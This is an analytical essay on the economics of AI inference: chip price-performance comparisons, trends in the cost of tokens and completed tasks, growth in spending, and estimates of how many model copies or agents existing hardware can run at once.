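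Memory capacity probably explains much of the rest. Eight H100s have 640 GB, and Qwen3.5 at 8 bits leaves about 240 GB of that for caches. Eight B300s have about 2,300 GB, and the 4-bit version leaves almost 2,100 GB, nearly nine times as much. This allows much larger batches when agent sessions are long, an advantage that peak operations per dollar doesn't measure.

The result also depends on the required output speed. A chip with the H100's bandwidth can read the hypothetical model at most 34 times a second. Near that speed, it can serve only a few users, so each token becomes very expensive. On DeepSeek R1, Patel and colleagues found that Blackwell produced 9.7 times as many tokens per dollar as the H100's generation at 40 tokens a second per user, and 65 times as many at 116. For this reason, SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* recommends comparing systems at the same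 speed, but the 12x figure is reported without a speed.

SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B — B300 vs H100 Performance per Dollar* compares the two chips at fixed speeds and finds the B300 5.4 to 7 times cheaper per token. Its text describes agent sessions with 8-bit numbers, but its chart label describes fixed-length prompts with 4-bit numbers. Either setup could explain why the gain is smaller than 12x, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

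Some of the measured gain comes from software, and manufacturers have the most reason to improve software for their newest chips. Throughput on the B200 doubled at some speeds in about four months, while the older H200 hardly improved because its software was already mature. For the very large model Kimi K3, Quilici and colleagues say that Nvidia and the vLLM developers haven't focused on the H100's generation. Part of the newer chips' advantage on that model may therefore come from poor tuning of the older ones.

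Nvidia says that differences in AgentX results reflect the serving systems rather than tuning for the benchmark, because every system receives the same recorded traffic. But Quilici and colleagues count more than 70 software changes that engineers at Nvidia, AMD and elsewhere made using AgentX as a guide. They expect most of these changes to help real users too, which seems likely for better caching. Some changes only move the delay elsewhere. One raised output by 141% but increased the typical wait for the first token from 36.5 to 59 seconds.

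AgentX doesn't check whether a model's answers are correct, so faulty software can also score well on it. In a separate test with a shared prefix of 127,500 tokens, one serving program found a hidden piece of text in only 2 of 128 attempts. It failed because it had put parts of the cache in the wrong place, an error that a speed test alone would have missed. After a correction, it found the text in all 128 attempts.

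The results for Rubin chips vary just as widely. Nvidia claims up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt at 160 tokens a second per user, a result that SemiAnalysis hadn't yet reviewed. In *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference TCO & Architecture Analysis*, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) measured 5 times the GB200's performance per dollar on early Rubin samples running DeepSeek R1, and they expected better software to raise that. Nvidia's figure is for a different model and a high speed, where the older system performs worst.

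For someone who rents chips, the gain also depends on market prices. At the late-November rents given earlier, a B300 was 2.4 to 3.7 times as expensive to rent as an H100, compared with 1.9 times as expensive to own by SemiAnalysis's figures. If the 12x figure uses those ownership costs, it shrinks to between 6x and 10x at market rents. Renting a B300 can therefore still be worth the higher price for long agent sessions.

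## What users pay, and why bills rise while prices fall

Companies that sell access to language models usually charge per million tokens. A customer can't work out the cost of a finished job from that price alone, because models differ in how much they write and how often they succeed.

Suppose an older model costs $10 per million tokens and writes 2,000 tokens when it tries to fix a software bug, so each attempt costs 2 cents. A newer model costs $1 per million tokens but writes 20,000 because it reasons at length first, so each attempt still costs 2 cents. If both succeed half the time, a fixed bug costs an average of 4 cents with either model. The *price per token* has fallen tenfold, but the *price per completed task* hasn't changed. If the newer model succeeded 80% of the time, a fixed bug would cost 2.5 cents.

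Many studies instead track the *price of a benchmark score*, meaning the price of the cheapest model that reaches that score. Researchers can measure this price per token or as the total cost of the tokens a model uses during the test. In the example, the price per token would fall tenfold, but the cost of the whole test would not fall.

### Token prices at a fixed score

Epoch AI compared prices per token on six benchmarks, using models released up to early 2025. Whenever a model set a record, Epoch took its score as a threshold and followed the price of the cheapest model that scored at least that high. Prices fell by a median of 50x a year, ranging from 9x to 900x depending on the benchmark and threshold.

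In March 2023, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, Microsoft's much smaller Phi 4 beat GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, for $0.12 per million tokens. The price of reaching that score therefore fell 310-fold in 21 months, or about 27x a year. Epoch estimates 40x a year because it fits a line through all the record-low prices instead of comparing only the first and last.

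The 900x figure is much less reliable. It appears to be based on the price of matching GPT-4o's score on the same questions. That price fell about 60-fold in seven months, from $7.50 to $0.12 per million tokens, and the trend includes only four models. A 900-fold fall over a full year would have brought the price below one cent.

The median rate of decline also depends on the period, rising from 50x to 200x a year when Epoch dropped all data from before 2024. Epoch left out reasoning models because they write so many more tokens that comparing prices per token would be misleading. For six of the trends, it checked the cost of running the whole test and found similar declines, though the largest gap was 200x a year against 400x. But developers may have trained some of the cheap models to do well on these benchmarks. Epoch later called the study less than ideal evidence, for this reason and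 because it excludes reasoning models.

### Counting every token

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) measured the cost of running whole benchmarks, including the tokens that reasoning models generate while thinking. It multiplied token counts from Epoch's test records by the lowest price any provider charged at the time. The prices came from archived pages of the comparison site Artificial Analysis, from April 2024 to November 2025.

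The study covers GPQA Diamond, a practice version of the American maths competition AIME, and SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix bugs in real software. GPQA Diamond has the most data, with 138 prices for 93 models, and SWE-bench has only 21 prices for 19 models. For each benchmark, the researchers fitted this formula:

log(cost of running the benchmark) = a + b × score + c × time

They converted each score to log-odds, ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), because scores can't exceed 100%. The constant c then gives the yearly change in cost at a fixed score. The main estimates leave out any model that an earlier one beat on both score and cost, since a customer looking for value would ignore it.

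The cost of reaching a fixed score fell 5.3x a year on GPQA Diamond (90% confidence interval 2.4x to 11.5x) and 11.7x on AIME (5.3x to 25.9x). The estimate for SWE-bench is 4.7x, but its interval runs from 0.7x to 32x, so the cost may not have fallen. The cost fell fastest for the highest scores. On GPQA Diamond, it fell 31x a year for the highest group of scores and 1.7x for the lowest.

These rates are far below Epoch's median of 50x. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that counting all the tokens, using more models and starting later each explain part of the gap. The later start seems the weakest explanation, because Epoch's rates rose when it excluded the early data.

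### Chips, competition and algorithms

To separate technical progress from shrinking profits, Gundlach and colleagues looked at *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Several providers can sell the same model, so none should be able to charge much more than it costs to run. For these models, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 4.6 a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7 on AIME.

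The researchers attribute the faster fall among closed models to competition. Their tables give figures for all models together instead of closed ones alone, and by those figures competition contributes 1.15x on GPQA Diamond (5.3 ÷ 4.6) and 2.5x on AIME (11.7 ÷ 4.7). They then divide the open-model trend by an older Epoch estimate of progress in chips. About 3x a year is left, which they attribute to algorithms in a broad sense that includes better data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs. For GPQA Diamond, the split is:

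5.3x total = 1.15x competition × 1.43x hardware × 3.2x algorithms

Gundlach and colleagues seem to make a small mistake in their hardware figure. They treat Epoch's 30% as a yearly fall in cost, which gives 1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.43x. But according to its title, the Epoch page they cite found 30% more *performance per dollar*, which is 1.30x. The table shows how the algorithmic share changes with this correction and with the hardware and rental figures from earlier sections.

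| Hardware assumption | Computation per dollar, yearly gain | Left for algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Original figure | 1.43x | 3.2x |
| Corrected to 30% more performance per dollar | 1.30x | 3.5x |
| Epoch's newer chip trend | 1.49x | 3.1x |
| H100 rents, early 2023 to October 2025 | 1.26x | 3.6x |
| Newer chip trend, with rents up 38% | 1.08x | 4.3x |
| B300's 12x gain over the H100 on agent work, spread over three years | 2.3x | 2.0x |

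The rise in rents came almost entirely after the study's data ended. That row therefore assumes token prices would have kept falling at the same rate while rents rose, but providers would probably have cut prices more slowly. The last row probably overstates the chips' contribution, because part of the 12x gain came from software and shorter number formats.

All these results fall within the original estimate's 90% interval of 1.5x to 6.8x. The choice of models affects the estimate much more. If the sample includes every open model, and not just those that offered a better score or a lower cost, the yearly fall on GPQA Diamond shrinks from 4.6x to 1.2x. Adjusting for hardware leaves 0.85x, which would mean algorithms got slightly worse. Gundlach and colleagues reply that developers design some models for speed or other abilities, so the cost of running those models on one benchmark is a poor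 measure of progress. That is reasonable, but it means the 3x estimate applies to the best-value models, not to AI in general.

Competition could also account for part of the 3x. Providers of open models can accept lower profits, or even losses, to win customers, and the method would attribute the resulting price cuts to better algorithms.

### Did competition take over in May 2024?

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) dates the start of competition-driven price cuts to May 2024. That month, OpenAI released GPT-4o at $5 per million input tokens, compared with $30 for the original GPT-4. The Chinese developer DeepSeek entered the market the same month at $0.14, and OpenAI followed in July with GPT-4o mini at $0.15.

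Du fitted separate price trends before and after each possible date, and picked the date where the split improved the fit most. The reported p-value of 0.005 overstates the certainty because Du searched many dates for the strongest result. Only 16 prices come from before the chosen date. Charts in *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* also bend around May 2024, possibly because cheap open models forced down the prices of later closed ones.

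The cause can't be identified from the change in the trend alone, since GPT-4o was both new and cheaper. Du attributes about 104% of the fall in costs to technology and −0.9% to chips. The technology share is whatever the other measured factors don't explain, so it could include shrinking profits.

The best evidence in Du's data that competition lowers prices comes from reasoning models. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1, and DeepSeek later offered its own reasoning model, R1, for $0.55. Du concludes that o1's price reflected market power more than the cost of running it. R1 may also have been cheaper to run, so competition may explain only part of the 27-fold gap.

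### A slower fall across the whole market

The cheapest models don't represent what is on sale. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models and estimated the price per token for a given level of capability in each month. From January 2025 to July 2026, that price fell by about 40% a year (95% interval of 10% to 59%), or by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

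Companies rarely cut the price of a model already on sale. Zhu followed the same models over time and found that their prices fell only 7% a year, while the average price of the tested models on sale rose by about 7%. Almost all the savings came from new models that outperformed older ones at about the same price, so a customer who stays with an old model misses most of those savings.

Half of the decline happened in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. Zhu found no decline between January and July 2026. When Zhu removed six benchmarks that may have leaked into training data, the models' ranking barely changed, but the yearly decline shrank from 40% to 29%, with an interval that includes zero.

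Even the cheapest models' prices fell more slowly in Zhu's data than in the other studies, at 37% to 57% a year depending on the capability required. The data cover a later period, including seven months in which the wider index didn't fall. Zhu's main index also gives every listing equal weight, which can make the fall look slower. Among 56 models with usage data for 2025, prices fell by a factor of about 7 a year with equal weights and 21 when popular models counted for more.

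Zhu's data can't show whether the price of a completed task rose or fell. One estimate shows prices rising 36% a year from April 2025, another shows them more than doubling from September 2025, and a third shows them falling 38% from March 2026. All three are consistent with no change. Artificial Analysis measured each model's token use only once, in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to earlier months. Zhu has withdrawn the per-task result that appeared in the first version of the paper.

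In September 2026, Epoch AI reported a much faster fall of 13x a year. Its researchers Emberson and Roodman looked for the cheapest way to complete a task at a given level, choosing among models, reasoning settings and token budgets. Zhu's per-task data includes only 14 of the 87 models on their list of cheapest options, which is too few to check their result. A customer would have to keep switching models and settings to get the full 13x.

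### Is the cost of long answers here to stay?

Customers who always want the best model have seen their costs rise. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on each benchmark grew 3x to 18x a year, though they had only five to seven such models per benchmark. Larger models and longer reasoning outweighed the fall in token prices. Among the best-value models, scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast when the researchers held the cost of running the test constant. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI.

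The philosopher Toby Ord compared the cost of running AI agents with human wages in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* He used data from METR, a research organisation that estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Ord divided the cost of running an agent on a task by the hours a person would need for it. At the task lengths where they were cheapest, agents cost between $0.40 (Grok 4) and $40 (o3) per hour of human work, compared with $120 for a software engineer. Agents cost far more near the limit of their abilities. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350.

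Models with longer time horizons also tended to cost more per hour, which Ord considers moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. He read the figures off a single chart with few models, and METR's prices for OpenAI's models may have been too high.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found instead that the cost of AI relative to human labour, measured at each model's time horizon, hadn't risen across successive frontier models. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, time horizons doubled about every three months. Redwood's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* adds that larger tasks cost more for people too, so a higher total cost doesn't make AI worse value. Ord's hourly figures already allow for this, so the disagreement is mainly about the data. Redwood's comparison seems stronger because it follows models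 over time, which Ord says his own analysis still needed.

Ord also argues that the burden will last. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over millions of users, but someone has to pay for each long answer a model writes. He thinks reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to use longer answers well. In a chart published by OpenAI, 100 times more inference computation raised o1's score on a maths test from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%, roughly half as large a gain. Matching the larger gain through training would therefore take a second 100-fold increase, or about 10,000 times more computation in total.

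Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that long answers can be expensive at first but argues that the cost soon falls. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost nearly three times as much, but the whole test cost about a third as much, which is the reverse of the bug-fixing example.

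Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given task falls very roughly 5x to 10x a year overall. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch says the trend may slow, because very small models may never become capable agents and distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use. It also considers the 10,000x figure unreliable, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the chart's computation axis and newer training methods are probably more efficient.

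Epoch's reply applies to a customer whose task stays the same. A company that wants an agent to fill in the same forms every month can wait a year and pay much less. But a customer who moves on to harder tasks as soon as a model can do them pays the high initial price each time.

### How much of a rising bill is rebound?

A bill is the price multiplied by the amount used. If the price falls to a fifth and use grows 20-fold, the bill quadruples. Economists call it *rebound* when a lower price leads to more use. In the Jevons paradox, mentioned earlier, the rebound outweighs the saving.

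Suppose a shop pays 10 cents each time a model answers a customer's message. At that price, it uses the model only for 10,000 complaints a month and pays $1,000. If the price falls to 1 cent, it may be worth having the model answer all 500,000 monthly messages, for $5,000. Agents can raise use much further, because one instruction can lead to hundreds of requests to the model.

According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. It spent $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing about 4x a year, and OpenAI's about 3x.

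In the half-year figures given earlier, serving customers took at most 29% of Anthropic's computation spending, and training, research and internal use took the rest. If the same split held in the third quarter, serving customers accounted for no more than about $2.9 billion of that bill. The 2023 total was only about 1% of the current rate, so nearly all of today's spending is growth, and customers using more as prices fell could directly explain at most roughly 29% of it.

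The true figure is probably well below that. If spending on customers also grew 4x a year while the price of a given capability fell 5x, use would have grown 20-fold. If lower prices alone caused this, each 1% fall in price would have raised use by almost 2% (ln 20 ÷ ln 5 = 1.86). But many customers came because newer models could do jobs that older ones couldn't, and spending totals don't distinguish them from customers who came because the price fell.

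Rebound can also affect the other 71%. Cheaper computation lets researchers run more experiments, and revenue from customers helps pay for them. But rents for most AI chips rose for much of 2026, so Anthropic's bill may have risen partly because computation became more expensive. The competition for better models described earlier probably drives most of the research spending, and it would give Anthropic a reason to keep spending even if customers didn't respond to lower prices.

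## How many copies can run at once

A developer that has just trained a model has enough chips to run a great many copies of it. The 6ND and 2N rules give a first estimate of how many. Training on D tokens in T seconds takes 6ND ÷ T operations a second, and writing one token takes 2N operations, so the same cluster can write 3D ÷ T tokens a second. If each copy writes s tokens a second:

Copies = 3D ÷ (T × s)

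Suppose the hypothetical model from earlier sections took 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, to train on its 20 trillion tokens. The training cluster can then generate 6.9 million tokens a second, enough for about 139,000 copies at 50 tokens a second each. The cluster would need about 3,500 H100s at 40% utilisation, so each chip would run about 40 copies.

The number of copies that can run on the chips used for training doesn't depend on the model's size. A model twice as large needs twice as many chips to train on the same text in the same time, but each copy also takes twice as much computation to run. More training per parameter raises the number of copies. If the developer trains on twice as much text in 100 days, it needs twice as many chips and can run twice as many copies afterwards. Reinforcement learning has the same effect, because it adds training computation without making the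 model larger.

### Reading, waiting and memory

The formula assumes that chips are used as fully when they serve a model as when they train it. If utilisation falls from 40% to 10%, the number of copies falls from 139,000 to 35,000.

Agents also read much more than they write. In the coding sessions behind *AA-AgentPerf*, a hardware test by Artificial Analysis, the average request has about 27,000 input tokens and the median answer has about 150. If the server already has 96% of the input in its cache, the share that was possible in SemiAnalysis's AgentX test, the chips must process about 1,080 new input tokens and write 150 for each request. Writing the answer takes three seconds and the tool call after it takes about one, so an agent uses about as much arithmetic as a copy that writes 300 tokens a second without stopping. At 40% utilisation, the cluster could run about 23,000 such agents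 with the cache and about 1,000 without it.

Long contexts can make memory bandwidth the tighter limit. At 50 tokens a second, each pass must finish in 20 milliseconds, and eight H100s can read about 540 GB in that time. After reading the model's parameters, they can read 440 GB of caches, enough for about 19 agents with AgentX's median context of 142,000 tokens. The whole cluster could serve about 8,000 agents, a seventeenth of the original estimate, though newer models with smaller caches would allow more.

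### Published estimates

In *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*, Lukas Finnveden applied the same reasoning to all the world's AI chips. He put their combined speed at 4×10^21 operations a second and assumed that a quarter of them would spend a year training one model. With 20 training tokens per parameter, as for Chinchilla, the largest model they could train has about 11 trillion parameters. The same chips could then write 23 million tokens a second, enough for roughly 500,000 streams at 50 tokens a second each.

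In this calculation, a larger cluster trains a larger model, so the number of copies grows only with the square root of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were operating at the end of 2025, four times Finnveden's total. That would double his estimate to a little under a million copies. Finnveden warned that many of the world's chips lack the memory to run such a large model, and he was unsure how fast future models would generate text.

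In the 2022 Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky calculated that the computation needed to train the first human-level AI could instead run several hundred million copies for about a year each. The computation used to train the hypothetical model would run only about 38,000 copies for a year at 50 tokens a second.

The difference comes from Karnofsky's assumptions about training. He took his cost estimates from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report and imagined a system, built around 2036, that could do anything a person can do remotely from a computer. In that framework, training costs vastly more than running the system, and a larger ratio between the two means the training budget can pay for more copies. His figure therefore depends on a forecast of how hard human-level AI will be to train, and has little bearing on current models.

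In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects that a developer could use its training resources to run millions of instances of a powerful future model, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He bases this on cluster sizes projected for about 2027. Epoch AI equates human thinking to roughly 8 tokens a second, so a million copies working at ten times that speed would need to generate about 83 million tokens a second.

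Clusters large enough for this already exist, at least for a model of modest size. Epoch AI puts xAI's Colossus 1 data centre at about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Even at 10% utilisation, it could generate 150 million tokens a second with the hypothetical model, enough for 1.8 million copies at ten times human speed. A larger model or long contexts would reduce that number. The upper end of Amodei's range, a hundred times human speed, looks harder to reach. Each copy would have to generate about 830 tokens a second, and Erdil's formula, described earlier, gives a maximum of around 380 for the hypothetical model unless it also guesses tokens ahead.

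Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* converts tokens into human working days and gives an estimate of about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval of 400,000 to around 300 million.

Epoch first estimated how many tokens GPT-5 produces in a day. OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models, and Epoch guessed that GPT-5 has 50 to 300 billion active parameters. At 5 to 30% utilisation, those chips could produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Usage figures gave an estimate of about 20 trillion, based on 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day at 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for customers who connect their own software to the model. Epoch combined the two approaches into a median of 19 trillion, which equals the output of 4.4 million copies each writing 50 tokens a second all day.

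Epoch then estimated how many tokens equal a day of human work. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours uses about 240,000 tokens, which implies 80 million workers. But on software tasks from METR, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, which implies only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch combined the two methods because neither conversion suits every kind of task. For example, GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person would need.

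Some older estimates divide the available computing power by that of a human brain. At 10^15 operations a second per brain, OpenAI's chips would amount to only about 100,000 workers. I see little reason to prefer that number, since nobody knows how much arithmetic a brain does and GPT-5 doesn't work like one.

### Models that think for longer

Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that far fewer copies will be able to run at once if developers improve their models by having them think for longer. If a new model needs 100 times as much inference per task, the same chips can work on only 1% as many tasks as they could with an equally capable model that answers directly. Running the first human-level systems might even cost more than employing the people they could replace.

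Suppose a task takes the hypothetical model 2,000 tokens. Its training cluster can finish about 3,500 such tasks a second, each in 40 seconds. If the task takes 200,000 tokens, the cluster finishes 35 a second. It can still run 139,000 copies if memory allows, but each takes 67 minutes per task. Ord notes in a footnote that slower copies may be the better description, and that daily output falls by the same factor either way. Longer chains of thought also fill more memory, so the number of copies would fall somewhat too.

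A commenter on *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* similarly argued that developers can use extra inference to get better answers instead of more parallel work. Finnveden replied that a long chain of thought can itself consist of a lot of mediocre thinking that adds up to something better.

Falling costs can later make up for the extra thinking. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives a rate of decline of 13x a year, at which a task that used 100 times as much inference would cost no more than the original after about 22 months. Part of that decline comes from cheaper chips, which don't help a developer that keeps the same cluster. If better algorithms alone cut the computation threefold a year, offsetting the 100-fold increase would take about four years. Ord's argument is about how much work a model can do on the day it is ready, so later savings don't refute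 it.

### Agents per megawatt

Tests on real chips give an estimate that doesn't depend on how much computation went into training. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) reports how many coding agents different systems can serve at once, per chip and per megawatt.

To build the test, Artificial Analysis recorded three freely available models fixing problems in public code repositories, in sessions of up to 200 turns. Each simulated agent replays these sessions one after another. After each tool call, the agent waits for a time drawn from real tool calls, with a median of about one second, according to the *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*.

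The launch version of the test doubled the number of agents until the system became too slow, then narrowed down the highest number the system could sustain. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the slowest tier required an output speed of at least 20 tokens a second for three-quarters of requests and a first token within 10 seconds for 95% of them. The middle tier required 60 tokens a second and a first token within 5 seconds, and the fastest required 180 tokens a second and a first token within 3 seconds. Operators could use caching, speculative decoding (guessing tokens ahead and then checking them), and separate machines for processing prompts and generating output, as they would with real customers.

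Nvidia published results for DeepSeek V4 Pro at 30 tokens a second, a tier that doesn't appear in the launch article:

| | GB300 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents per megawatt | 61,400 | 2,600 |
| Agents per chip | 57.5 | 1.4 |
| Implied power per chip (watts) | 940 | 540 |

The 24-fold gap per megawatt probably overstates the difference between the chips. Nvidia tuned the GB300 system itself, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 without a vendor's help. The model also has 1.6 trillion parameters, which leave little memory for caches on eight H200s. On AgentX, Nvidia measured a gap of up to 15-fold between the same two chips.

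Software matters at least as much in the comparison with AMD. *NVIDIA AgentPerf and the Battle to Define the Agent Infrastructure Benchmark* (Callahan, 2026) gives 91,507 agents per megawatt for the GB300 and only 3,551 for AMD's MI355X, at 20 tokens a second for each agent. These figures are second-hand, but the GB300 figure is consistent with Nvidia's, as both imply about 1.8 million tokens a second per megawatt if every agent writes at once. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 GB300 vs MI355X* tests a different model and finds a much smaller gap, with the GB300 producing only 79% more tokens per chip than the MI355X at 130 tokens a second. Artificial Analysis also set up the AMD system itself and expected AMD's results to improve.

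At 61,400 agents per megawatt, a one-gigawatt data centre would run 61 million agents. This estimate is too high because the test measured only the power used by the chips and their memory, and left out ordinary processors, networking and cooling. If the whole site needs 2 kilowatts per chip, 0.6 more than the GB300's maximum of 1.4, a gigawatt supports 500,000 chips and about 29 million agents.

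AgentPerf imitates the delay of a tool call without running the tool, so it leaves out the power that tools use. If each agent's programs and software tests used an average of 10 watts, they would add almost 0.6 kilowatts per chip and reduce the total to about 22 million agents. An operator also needs spare capacity for busy hours, and a developer uses many of its chips for research. Epoch assumed that OpenAI used 44% of its computing power to run models. At that share, just under 10 million agents could run at once.

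This is still a very large number, but it is far below what the 2N rule predicts. DeepSeek V4 Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token. With 8-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, a GB300 should write about 20,000 tokens a second, enough for 680 agents at 30 tokens a second each. In the test, a GB300 ran 57.5, about a twelfth as many. A gap of this size is to be expected, because the earlier corrections for reading and memory reduced the hypothetical model's 139,000 copies by factors of 6 and 17.

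Artificial Analysis now publishes curves of total throughput against speed instead of leading with agents per megawatt. Total throughput counts input tokens, including cached ones, as well as output tokens, so converting it into a number of agents requires knowing how much each agent reads.

### How many agents people run

Companies use far fewer agents than these limits allow. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August, agents in its research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. That is about 25 agent-hours per human workday, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each person. Until June, the agents had run for fewer total hours than the staff worked. The count covers most of OpenAI's internal use.

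The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower. Usage varies so widely that the average of 3.1 agent-workdays may describe few researchers well.

Peter Steinberger, an engineer at OpenAI, ran about 100 coding agents on his open-source project OpenClaw for 30 days. They reviewed proposed changes, looked for security flaws, removed duplicate bug reports and wrote fixes. OpenAI covered the bill, which was $1.3 million for 603 billion tokens and 7.6 million requests, according to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*. That is about $13,000 per agent, or $18 an hour for each one. Without the faster, more expensive mode Steinberger chose, the bill would have been about $300,000, or roughly $4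 an hour per agent.

Nearly all the tokens the agents processed must have been input, most of it probably text that the model had already read. Each request averaged about 79,000 tokens, and each agent processed about 2,300 tokens a second. An agent that wrote 50 tokens a second without a break would produce only 2% of that.

Hardware may account for only a small part of the $4. If a GB300 rented for $7.19 an hour, the lower B300 price given earlier, and served 57.5 agents, each agent would cost about 13 cents an hour. Steinberger mostly used GPT-5.5, which may need far more hardware per agent than DeepSeek V4 Pro. OpenAI's prices also have to help pay for research and training.

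### Why a copy isn't a worker

A copy can run all day, and it writes faster than a person can think. At 50 tokens a second, it produces 4.3 million tokens in 24 hours. If each token were worth as much as a token of human thought, one copy would do the work of 18 people. The range that Epoch took from METR's tasks implies that one copy would do the work of between half a person and five people. The hypothetical cluster's 139,000 copies could therefore do the work of 75,000 to 2.5 million people, before any correction for reading or memory.

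Even this range applies only to tasks that the model can do. If a model can't negotiate a contract, ten thousand copies of it can't either, and most jobs include some tasks that the model can't do. Epoch therefore doesn't claim that OpenAI could replace 7 million employees.

Finnveden's calculation suggests another reason for caution. The world could produce far more tokens a second than it has AI researchers, so if each token were worth a second of a researcher's thought, AI would already be doing nearly all the research. When AI first contributes more to research than people do, the average token will probably still be worth much less than a second of thought, and the system would make up for this by thinking at length, dividing up tasks or trying many solutions.

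Copies also have to wait for things that more chips can't speed up. Amodei points out that the physical world and other software may limit how fast the copies work. An agent that needs the result of a two-day laboratory experiment has to wait two days, however fast it writes.

Human attention can also limit how many agents run at once. Over six months of use at OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Suppose an agent works on a task for six hours and needs ten minutes of someone's time. One person can then keep at most 36 agents busy, so 139,000 agents would need almost 4,000 people supervising them at any given moment.

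## How efficiency gains multiply across copies

When a developer halves the cost of running its model, every copy gets cheaper at once, so a budget that paid for 1,000 copies now pays for 2,000. A company that wants 1,000 human programmers to learn a new skill, however, has to pay to train each one.

Each improvement multiplies the number of copies only once. If a budget pays for 1,000 copies and the cost per copy halves, the same budget pays for 2,000, and that number stays the same until something else improves. Growth compounds only if improvements continue. If the cost halves every year, the budget pays for 4,000 copies after two years and 8,000 after three. Chip designers and human researchers can supply all of these improvements, though copies that help with the research could speed them up.

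### Growth per dollar

Each year, a dollar buys about 1.49 times as much peak computation as the year before, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of about 3. If the two gains are independent, the same budget pays for about 4.5 times as many equally capable copies after one year (1.49 × 3) and about 90 times as many after three years.

Small errors in the yearly rate become large ones over three years. Gundlach and colleagues' 90% interval for the algorithmic gain was 1.5x to 6.8x. Improvements in training alone would give a gain of about 1.7x, because a method that cuts training costs to a third typically shrinks the model by less than half.

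| Algorithmic gain per year | Copies per dollar after one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 2.2x | 11x |
| 1.7x | 2.6x | 17x |
| 3x | 4.5x | 90x |
| 6.8x | 10x | 1,000x |

All four rows assume that chips keep improving at 1.49x a year and that buyers get the full benefit. Rising rents can delay that benefit, as they did for much of 2026.

### Counting better chips twice

Worldwide, the number of copies also depends on how much companies spend on chips. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. Because this figure measures computing power rather than the number of chips, it already includes improvements in the chips, and multiplying it by 1.49 would count those improvements twice. Dividing it by 1.49, the yearly gain from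 better chips, suggests that spending grew about 1.7x a year.

Copies can also run on chips sold in earlier years, so the total capacity in operation matters more than new sales. Epoch AI estimates that this total has grown about 3.3x a year since 2022, an average that includes the 2023 surge in chip sales. From the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, it grew 2.6x. If sales keep growing 2.5x a year, the total will eventually grow at close to that rate, because recent chips make up most of it.

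With 2.6 times as much computation and a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency, the world could run about 7.8 times as many equally capable copies after a year. The 2.6x already includes the 1.49x, so multiplying by it again would wrongly raise the total to almost 12x.

### Why capacity for agents grew faster

Peak computation is a poor measure of how many agents a chip can serve, because long texts fill its memory first. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore introduced an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Using this index, Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the world's capacity to serve agents grew 4.6× in a year, while 8-bit computation grew 2.6×.

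The index estimates how many requests a chip can handle at once when each has 262,000 tokens in its cache and about 1,000 new tokens to process, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) on the Russian technology site iXBT. For the hypothetical model from earlier sections, one such request needs about 43 GB of cache. In Li's calculation, a GB300 can handle eight times as many requests as an H200, although it does only about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations a second. Nvidia's Blackwell chips supplied about 73% of the world's capacity for agents but only 50% of the world's peak computation.

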